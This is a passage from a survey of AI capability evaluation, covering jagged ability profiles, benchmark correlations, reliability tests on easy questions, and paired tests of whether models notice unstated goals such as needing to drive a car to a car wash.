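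The weaknesses behind the low scores may also be less noticeable in ordinary use than in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long transcript each time, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. These workarounds are useful but can fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated context.

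A single total can hide such a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely impaired by amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises averaging because strengths can offset severe weaknesses, and recalculates the total using methods that penalise weak abilities to different degrees. The method can change the total greatly. For example, a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

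These scores are now old. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand using the published tasks, but graders may disagree about the score.

### Rating what each question demands

Categories of human ability may not suit machines, and an average benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both problems in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating the questions before scoring the models.

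Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. This puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. After checking that GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of five people, the researchers had it rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales.

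Researchers can measure one of a model's abilities by selecting the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand for that ability and fit a curve. The ability score is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Its accuracy on the questions used for that curve was 62%. Adding enough copies of the hardest questions would lower this to below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3.

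The profiles help to predict failures. A model with level 2 on some ability will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however strong its other abilities are. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to forecast success from the ratings. They tested how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would achieve 50%. Averaged over 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones, the program achieved 84% on familiar kinds of question, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. Someone who knows what each question requires can therefore partly predict failures that look haphazard to a user.

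The results also suggest where different strengths come from. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. The study covered 15 language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. It tested no people, so the profiles can show which demands a model can't meet, but not whether its pattern of strengths differs from the human one.

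### Why benchmark scores rise together

Some evidence seems to count against jaggedness, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for those in different categories.

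Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) takes this further with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, had the largest weight, 0.30, and SimpleBench, which asks trick questions about everyday situations, had a weight of 0.27. Models that knew more science also tended to be better at common sense, which is roughly what a defender of the comprehension claim would predict.

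The analysis found only one other component that stood out from noise, and it barely did. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest.

The cause of the general factor is less clear. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for each improvement. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The difference matters for the comprehension claim because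 understanding of people's goals should come with general progress in a deep world, but somebody has to work on it in a contingent one.

The correlations also arise partly because benchmarks often include models released years apart. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that such models differ on almost any task. GPT-2, from 2019, is worse than a 2025 model at nearly everything, so including both makes scores on any two benchmarks correlate, even if the benchmarks would rank models from the same year differently.

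Jaggedness is measured by comparing each model with people, so even a perfect correlation between test scores across models would not rule it out. Suppose people average 30% on a mathematics test, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and 90% on a test of everyday errands, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Invented model | Mathematics | z | Errands | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | +1 | 60% | −3 | 2 |
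| B | 70% | +2 | 70% | −2 | 2 |
| C | 90% | +3 | 80% | −1 | 2 |

The correlation between the two tests across the models is exactly 1, so one general factor explains all the variation. Yet every model scores well above the average person at mathematics and below the average person at errands, with a gap of four standard deviations between the two scores. Both abilities improve from model A to model C, but the gap stays the same.

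Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. He tracks those correlations over time, using 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks.

In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team, the group behind the 18 scales, explains why these methods can miss a weakness. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, doesn't help explain why one model scores higher than another, so the analysis won't detect it. The result also depends on which models are tested, and studies of language models have found one, two and three factors. The team also calls it inconsistent to believe that models have only one to three underlying abilities and are jagged. That seems too strong. The invented models share a single factor, yet each has a large gap, and the team's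 own explanation shows how this can happen.

### Are profiles becoming smoother?

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, presents the newest data and analyzes people and models together. Epoch AI's index places all models on one scale. A single scale stops working when people are included, because most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ranking of people and models can be accurate for both kinds of task.

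The lab therefore rates each test-taker on four abilities. Each benchmark has a difficulty and weights for how much it draws on each ability, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as the weighted abilities increase relative to the difficulty. This version predicted scores left out of the analysis far better than a single scale did. The lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that best define them, and compared the models with nine human groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts.

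At the end of August 2026, the best models outperformed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. On a chemistry test, for example, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%. The lab cautions that such tests reward broad recall more than the ability to do science. On "fluid intelligence" (abstract puzzles), the best models had probably passed the average person but remained below experts. On long agentic tasks, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. People appear ahead on the fourth ability, answering older benchmark questions, only because nobody had run those benchmarks on current models.

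If recent trends continue, the lab expects models to match experts at puzzles by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. These dates are fragile because only 6% of possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the lab had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person at puzzles.

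Models are improving quickly in the weak spots that existing benchmarks measure, but this doesn't necessarily make their profiles more even. A model could surpass people at everything and still have a very uneven profile if it were slightly better than them at puzzles and vastly better at chemistry. Weak spots probably affect the risk of accidents more than unevenness does.

The same difficulty arises when we extend the Gemini example to GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports a score of 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and R&D World lists 100% on AIME 2025. Under the formula, these scores give a J of about 0.67, down from Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91. But a perfect scorer would get 0.47, so we can learn almost nothing about later models from these two tests.

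The gap can reappear on harder tests. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules players have to work out as they play. But people who design new benchmarks look for things that models can't do, and Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when top models do badly on them. The trend will therefore tend to look too smooth when measured on old tests and too jagged when measured on new ones. To settle the question, researchers would have to choose a broad set of tasks in advance and give it to successive models and to the same group of people.

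### How much of this concerns goals and context

Five of these approaches have produced scores for real models, but only two score reasoning about other people's minds separately. Neither of the tests in Morris and colleagues' example requires it. Epoch AI's general factor includes results from SimpleBench, which partly tests this reasoning, but combines them with other scores. The Policy Lab doesn't measure it separately among its four abilities, although an agent may need it to finish a long task. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also proposes comparing models with people on ten cognitive faculties, but the profiles it presents are for hypothetical systems.

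Hendrycks and colleagues give two points out of 100 to common sense, two to theory of mind (working out what other people know and think) and one to planning. GPT-5 received all five. One of their sample questions describes a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and asks whether a shopper who picks it up is likely to know. That tests comprehension, but the model doesn't have to work out for itself what to think about. A model could answer every such question correctly and still recommend walking to the repair shop. The skill closest to acting on an unstated wish is remembering a user's preferences and applying them unprompted. Hendrycks and colleagues count it under long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero.

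Zhou and colleagues devote one of their 18 scales to modelling other minds and another to recognising which information is relevant. Most of the 20 benchmarks they examined did not require modelling other minds. Only about 300 of the 16,108 questions could be used to measure that ability, so they advise caution about their finding that reasoning models are better at it. They drew their benchmarks mainly from recent AI conferences, and they conclude that the field has few good tests of this ability.

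## Benchmarks of tasks that people find easy

Most benchmarks measure how hard a task a model can do. A few check whether a model succeeds every time at tasks that nearly everyone can do. A model's consistency on elementary tasks, across repeated attempts and close variants, is called its reliability floor. Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of this floor, on 24 November 2026. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions for experts.

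### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts that were widely shared because a leading model had got something elementary wrong. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and identified 23 narrow skills that the prompts required. Then they wrote new questions for each skill, so that the questions could not have been in any model's training data.

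To become a "seed", a question had to depend on a single skill, so that a failure would point to a particular weakness. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate question four times to each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. The question also had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a failure had to look absurd for such a capable system, a quality they call "Shock Value". 321 questions met all the criteria.

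Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed prompt and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). For every seed in the final set, at least three of four human raters gave the right answer. Images appear in 79 families, and the other 57 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private to stop developers from training on them.

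### From 97% to 86%

*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the probability that all k succeed. Kelly and colleagues extend both measures from single prompts to families of prompts. Under family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, a total of 16 correct answers. Family pass@4 is more lenient, and Faisal describes it as solving the family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

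Even rare mistakes sharply lower a prompt's score on the strict measure, pass^4. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times, which gives 15 possible sets of four attempts. Pass^4 is usually estimated as the proportion of those sets that contain no error. If one of the six answers is wrong, five sets contain no error, so the prompt scores 33%. If two are wrong, only one set is free of errors, and the score drops to 7%.

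OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on the stricter measure, family pass^4. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. On that stricter measure, Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Yet every model solved at least 98.5% of the families at least once.

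Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of answering a prompt correctly, and its attempts are independent, its chance of answering correctly four times in a row is 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or about 89%. Its chance of giving all 16 correct answers that a whole family requires is 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 61%.

The leading models scored much higher than 61%, so their mistakes can't be random slips that are equally likely on any question. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a family score of 92.4%, when independent slips at its error rate would have given it about 70%. It got roughly 72 of its 3,264 answers wrong and lost the equivalent of about ten families, or around seven wrong answers for each family lost. Most of its mistakes must therefore come from a few families.

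This makes it harder to tell whether the failures come from lack of ability or from inconsistency. A model that lacked a skill would fail the families that test it every time, but the top five models solved every family at least once. Random errors would be spread much more widely. The results fit a model that has the skill but tends to fail to apply it to particular pictures or wordings. If so, asking the same question again will help less than the independence calculation suggests, because the second attempt involves the same difficulty as the first.

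The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the leading models, though the comparison is rough because the raters' figure may not cover all the variations. A person with a 90.8% chance of getting each question right, independent of the others, would answer 16 questions without a mistake only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster too, which would make the true figure higher, but we would have to give people the same 16 trials to know. The benchmark is strong evidence that models are unreliable at easy tasks, but weaker evidence that they are less reliable than people.

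Kelly and colleagues limited the test to single questions without tools, so that the scores would reflect the model and not the software around it. For agents, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of model development, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability rose moderately in highly structured settings and hardly at all on open-ended tasks. The study behind the tracker tested agents built on 14 models, using general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. The researchers ran each task five times with the instructions reworded, and also introduced faults into the tools. An agent that handles a customer's complaint correctly may therefore mishandle the same complaint when it is worded differently.

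### Looking at a picture more than once

Most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam were mistakes in visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these visual tasks than with tasks involving text and symbols.

ActiveVision, a benchmark from July 2026 described in *An Exam for Active Observers*, may explain why. Its designers wanted problems that nobody could solve by describing a picture once and then reasoning from the description. A program first draws a scene, such as a tangle of closed loops, so that the correct answer is known. An image generator then redraws the scene as a realistic photograph, such as one of ropes on driftwood. To answer, a viewer has to search the whole picture, follow a line through it or compare fine details in different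 places.

Claude Fable 5 topped most leaderboards for reasoning and coding at the time, but it solved three of the 85 problems, or 3.5%. GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model, solved 10.6%. The human participants averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per problem.

When counting objects, the models missed a larger share as the number of objects grew. When tracing a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. When comparing two panels, they tended to report no difference. In the tasks that asked which items had changed, GPT-5.5 at its three highest effort settings missed every real difference and never reported a false one.

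With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% whether or not it was given the picture. With the picture, raising its reasoning effort to the maximum improved the score to 10.6% but multiplied the cost per problem nearly a hundredfold. More reasoning can't supply details that the model didn't get from the image.

Scores improved more when the researchers let three agents write and run their own image-processing programs. Claude Fable 5 rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, while GPT-5.5 reached 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 24.7%. The agents' programming skill compensated for their weak vision, but they still needed vision to check the programs. In one maze, the code misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and traced a route through it. The agent accepted the route, although the mistake was easy to see in the marked-up picture.

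ActiveVision is better evidence of a missing ability than Humanity's First Exam, because the models failed nearly everything on it. But its pictures are synthetic, and its scoring is all or nothing, so a model that counts 11 loops out of 12 gets the same score as one that counts three. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since July, and the July results may not apply to them.

Stanford HAI contrasts 50.1% accuracy at reading analog clocks with a gold medal in mathematics. This compares the best model on one test with the best model on another, so it is stronger evidence of uneven ability across the field than within a single system.

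### Details that don't matter and details that do

Models also fail some easy questions that contain no images, and these failures are harder to attribute to poor vision. The best-known examples come from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They changed the names and numbers in arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics. In another version, they added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. For example, a problem about how many kiwis a boy picked over three days included the remark that five of the last day's kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.

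Accuracy fell by up to about 65 percentage points when Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to grade-school math problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, lost about 17 points. The researchers concluded that models were matching patterns from their training instead of reasoning.

More charitably, a model that subtracts the small kiwis may be misapplying a convention of school exercises, where the author usually includes a number because the pupil needs it. That would still be a mistake, but one about what the questioner was doing, so it would be more relevant to the comprehension claim than a miscounted rope.

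The size of the drop reflects models from 2024. The much smaller drop for o1-preview suggested that training in reasoning helps, and Kelly and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning helps more with text than with pictures also suggests this. Cheaper models still have weaknesses, at least on versions of the problems with changed numbers. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and found that their failures on some of these problems were systematic rather than random. By concentrating on the versions most likely to cause failures, they could estimate a failure rate with up to 156 times fewer runs. However, they tested small models and did not add irrelevant remarks to the problems, so their results do not establish how a late-2026 frontier model would handle the kiwi problem.

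Faulty questions can also make a model look worse than it is. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine popular benchmarks, with a rate of 42% for GSM8K. The report's chart labels this figure as precision among 50 questions, so it may describe only questions that a statistical method had flagged as suspicious. In that case, the rate for the whole benchmark would be much lower. Still, when a model scores in the high nineties, a few errors in the answer key can account for many of the answers marked wrong.

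SimpleBench does the reverse of the kiwi problem by leaving the relevant fact unstated. In one sample question, someone adds ice cubes to a frying pan minute by minute while an egg cooks. The reader gets an average, which invites calculation, and has to say how many whole cubes remain in the pan. The answer is none, because ice melts in a hot pan, so a model can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the question wrong.

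In 2024, the leading models scored anywhere from less than half to slightly more than half of what people scored on similar questions. By November 2025, the SimpleBench leaderboard listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%, compared with 83.7% for a group of nine people. The gap was already small, and several generations of models have appeared since, so SimpleBench can no longer support a claim that frontier models lack common sense, though it may show that they lacked it recently.

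### Do these benchmarks only collect failures?

Because its designers looked for questions that models get wrong, Humanity's First Exam doesn't measure how often a model fails at easy questions in general. A benchmark drawn at random from everyday requests would probably produce higher scores.

But the filter was fairly loose. Five models each tried every candidate question four times, and one wrong answer in those 20 attempts was enough for a question to qualify. If every model erred at random on 3% of attempts, about 46% of ordinary questions would have qualified. The five models were also older than those that now lead the ranking, so GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are not simply the result of someone picking questions that it had failed.

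The other half of the objection is that developers soon overcome whatever weakness a benchmark exposes. For example, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles, in April 2026. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model. That score used the foundation's standard harness, a program that connects a model to the test and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% with a different connection, called a Provider Adapter.

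A weakness that looked fundamental in April had mostly disappeared by autumn, and 37 percentage points of the final score depended on the setup. A low score, including one on ActiveVision, may therefore not reflect a permanent limit. Humanity's First Exam may also soon stop being difficult, since the best model already fails only about ten families of tasks.

Rapid progress on a benchmark doesn't prove that the reliability floor has risen everywhere, because developers may fix the weakness that everyone is measuring and leave others alone. Keeping most of the questions private helps, but developers can still train on similar ones. Google DeepMind is running a competition until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. New questions will keep the benchmark difficult but make scores from different editions hard to compare. A better measure of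 progress might be the proportion of entries that the models get wrong. If people have to try more questions to find each failure, the floor is rising, even if each new edition looks as hard as the last.

### Perception and context

Humanity's First Exam contains very little about what people want. It has eight prompts on causal and counterfactual reasoning and 16 on commonsense and physical reasoning, which together make up about 4% of the benchmark. The commonsense questions cover topics such as gravity and whether an object still exists when it is out of sight. The causal prompts form only two families, so failing one family would halve a model's score in that category.

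A larger category, with 52 prompts, tests whether a model obeys strict instructions about what to include, what to avoid or how to format an answer. Failures on these prompts matter to users and don't involve visual perception. But the prompts state each requirement outright, so breaking one is different from failing to notice something the user left unsaid.

The clock readings, the ActiveVision results and most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam are therefore failures of perception, and they are almost no evidence against the comprehension claim. The kiwi and ice-cube questions do concern context, because the model has to decide which facts are relevant to the answer. But the evidence from these questions is the oldest, and models have improved most clearly on them.

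Even these questions state the goal, which is to find a number of kiwis or ice cubes. The reader only has to work out which facts affect that number. When someone asks whether to walk or drive to a repair shop, the reader also has to infer that the car needs to get there.

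## Paired tests of whether models notice an unstated goal

Weeraman's question about the repair shop resembles a better-known one. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive, and all four told him to walk. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that a discussion of the post on the forum Hacker News drew 943 comments.

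Later that month Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 chose driving. Opper then ran the test ten more times with each model. Five models chose driving every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never.

A model that picked at random would get ten right answers in a row about once in 1,000 tries, so the five perfect records are almost certainly not luck. But they could come from a general preference for driving, and some of the models' reasons had nothing to do with the car needing to be at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar argued for driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but chose walking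 every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the car wash anyway, but it still chose walking.

### Is the question ambiguous?

Many people also get the question wrong. Rapidata, a company that collects answers from the public, gave 10,000 people the same question with the same two buttons, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten runs. Some of the people who chose walking may have tapped a button without thinking, and others may have understood the question differently.

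The question leaves out where the car is. If it is already at the car wash, walking is the right answer. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a user who called the question a "Stupid and unclear example", and mentions others who thought a chatbot should ask for more information. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, replied that such requests would get annoying very quickly. A sensible listener usually doesn't need to ask, because someone wondering whether to drive to the car wash presumably has the car at home.

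Jo used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a distance of 100 metres to test how much the missing information matters. In 20 runs of the bare question, the model never recommended driving. When Jo added that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway, it recommended driving in six of 20 runs. For this model at least, ambiguity can explain only a minority of the failures.

Jo also challenged the wrong answers by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" The model then corrected itself in 19 of the 20 original runs. The question is a strong hint, but it could help only because the model had already learned that washing a car requires the car.

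### Scoring a pair of questions

As with the repair-shop question, a model that always recommends driving will get the car wash question right without considering the car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second question where walking is the right answer because the reason to drive has been removed, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

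The need for the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact about the goal that rules out the answer a surface cue suggests. Here the cue is the short distance. Li and colleagues write each scenario in an "Active" version, where the constraint applies, and a "Removed" version, where it doesn't. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch.

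We can call the action that respects the constraint the cautious one. Selectivity measures how far a model's choice changes when the constraint is removed:

selectivity = share of cautious answers with the constraint − share of cautious answers without it

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the constraint applied and 18% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18, or about 0.82. A perfect model would score 1. A model that always recommended driving, or always recommended walking, would score 0.

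The 0.18 is Opus 4.6's rate of over-activation, which means acting as if a constraint applied when it does not. Most tests of hidden constraints contain only Active questions, so they can't detect this error. They would give Opus 4.6 a perfect score, although its average accuracy over both versions is (1.00 + 0.82) ÷ 2, or 0.91. In general:

Active accuracy − average accuracy = ½ × (over-activation rate − rate of missed constraints)

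The usual scoring therefore gives too high a score to any model that invents constraints more often than it misses them, and would give too low a score to a model that misses them more often.

Over-activation is often the less serious mistake. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol but still gets the card, whereas someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. Testing for over-activation matters here mainly as a check on how a model reaches its right answers. If its recommendation stays the same after the reason for it is removed, the model probably wasn't relying on that reason.

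### How distance changes the answer

Li and colleagues first studied seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers can see the exact probability such a model gives each possible next word, so they don't need to ask the same question many times. The team gave each model the car wash question, added "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "WALK" and "DRIVE". Six of the seven models gave "WALK" the higher probability in all six phrasings of the question, and each of those six gave it average odds of at least about nine to one.

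The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far. Driving to the car wash is right at any distance, so a model whose answer was determined by the constraint would always favour driving.

The preference for walking weakened with distance in almost the same way for both trips. The correlation between the two curves was between 0.80 and 0.97 in every model. The need for the car reduced the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount at every distance, but in the six failing models distance still determined whether the answer was to walk or drive. Qwen3-32B, for example, switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it would have recommended walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

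The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, though its curve sloped like the other models'. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, at about 2.5 to one, so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to produce the right answer.

Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences this model's decision but does not govern it. Their standard is strict, because they expect a model governed by the constraint to have a flat curve. A thoughtful person might also be surer about driving to a distant car wash than to a near one, because the distance is a second reason to drive. But their next study supports their reading, since the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, got only 32% of similar questions right.

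They found the same pattern with a petrol station and a tyre shop, and when they varied the prices at a cheap shop that couldn't provide the service the person needed. With the cheap shop, though, the constraint shifted the curve so far that five of the six models rejected the shop at every price, so a constraint can completely outweigh a cue.

These measurements capture the answer a model gives before it writes any reasoning. The results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering, which many people use.

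### Which hidden constraints cause trouble

In the second study, Li and colleagues used a set of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), to find out how far the problem extends beyond car washes. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models and sorted the constraints into five kinds.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
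| Procedural: a step or time window is missing | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the service is not on offer | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition fails | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Overall accuracy was 84.2% when a constraint applied, so the models noticed most constraints. Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. On these, GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, Llama 4 Scout 29.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1%. In 19 scenarios with several versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a car wash "literally 50 meters" away, to 84.3% with a weak one, such as a car wash two miles away.

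When Li and colleagues rewrote the prompts to remove the constraint, average accuracy dropped to 73.9%. This suggests that some of the right answers came from caution, but the rewritten prompts often differed in other ways. In one case, a trip to wash the car before a journey became a trip to collect a gift card for a friend's birthday. Only four of the 100 pairs the researchers checked were similar enough for a clean comparison. HOB is therefore better evidence about which constraints models miss than about how selective they are.

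### One hundred matched pairs

For the third study, CORE-100, Li and colleagues built pairs that differ as little as possible. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by a quarter of a word on average and by no more than two words. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers finalized each batch of scenarios before showing it to any model. The final set has 100 scenarios. Ten models each chose between two labelled options seven times for each version.

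| Model | Accuracy when the constraint applies | Over-activation | Selectivity | Accuracy on presence constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
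| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | |

On average, the best models score close to the human raters. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher. The next three models scored slightly lower, but the differences are small enough that the choice of scenarios could explain them. A new group of people would probably score a little lower than these raters did, because a scenario qualified only if these same raters agreed about it.

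All ten models over-activated more often than they missed a constraint, so the usual scoring, which counts only Active questions, overstates how well they all did. Counting both versions also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 drops three places to fourth and GPT-5.4 drops two to ninth, while DeepSeek R1 moves up three places to second.

These errors followed a pattern. Claude Opus 4.6's usual answer changed correctly between the two versions in 81 scenarios. In the other 19, it stayed with the cautious action in both versions, and it did not usually miss the constraint in any scenario. Llama 4 Scout kept the cautious action in both versions of 39 scenarios and the tempting one in both versions of 19.

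The ten models still did worst on presence constraints, with an overall accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.92 or more on every other kind. One question asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 was especially uneven, scoring 0.47 on presence constraints and perfectly on the other four kinds.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, made no mistakes on presence constraints, and two other models scored 0.96. A few models that failed often account for much of the low average. The average also comes from just 16 scenarios, and Li and colleagues had not committed to this comparison in advance, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

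The researchers also tested adding a clause that stated the missing fact, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.97. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's light gray cover, made almost no difference. The model could use the fact when given it but often failed to supply it on its own. This counts more against the application claim than the comprehension claim, although we can't tell from answers alone what a model represents internally.

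### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If models have the relevant knowledge, the right instruction might get them to use it. Jo had Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe the situation, task, action and result before answering, a job-interview format known as STAR. The model had never recommended driving when it had no help, but it did so in 17 of 20 runs with this format. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those runs, and as getting the person there in the other three.

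The improvement may depend on what else is in the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a follow-up in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs with the STAR format on its own. When the format was placed inside two longer prompts like those in working products, the model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one and six of 20 with the other.

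In the batch with six successes, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving. The other four answers that recommended driving didn't mention it. These counts are approximate because a program made them by matching phrases. Still, the batch seems to include both models' typical failures: mentioning the constraint without acting on it, and recommending the right action without mentioning it.

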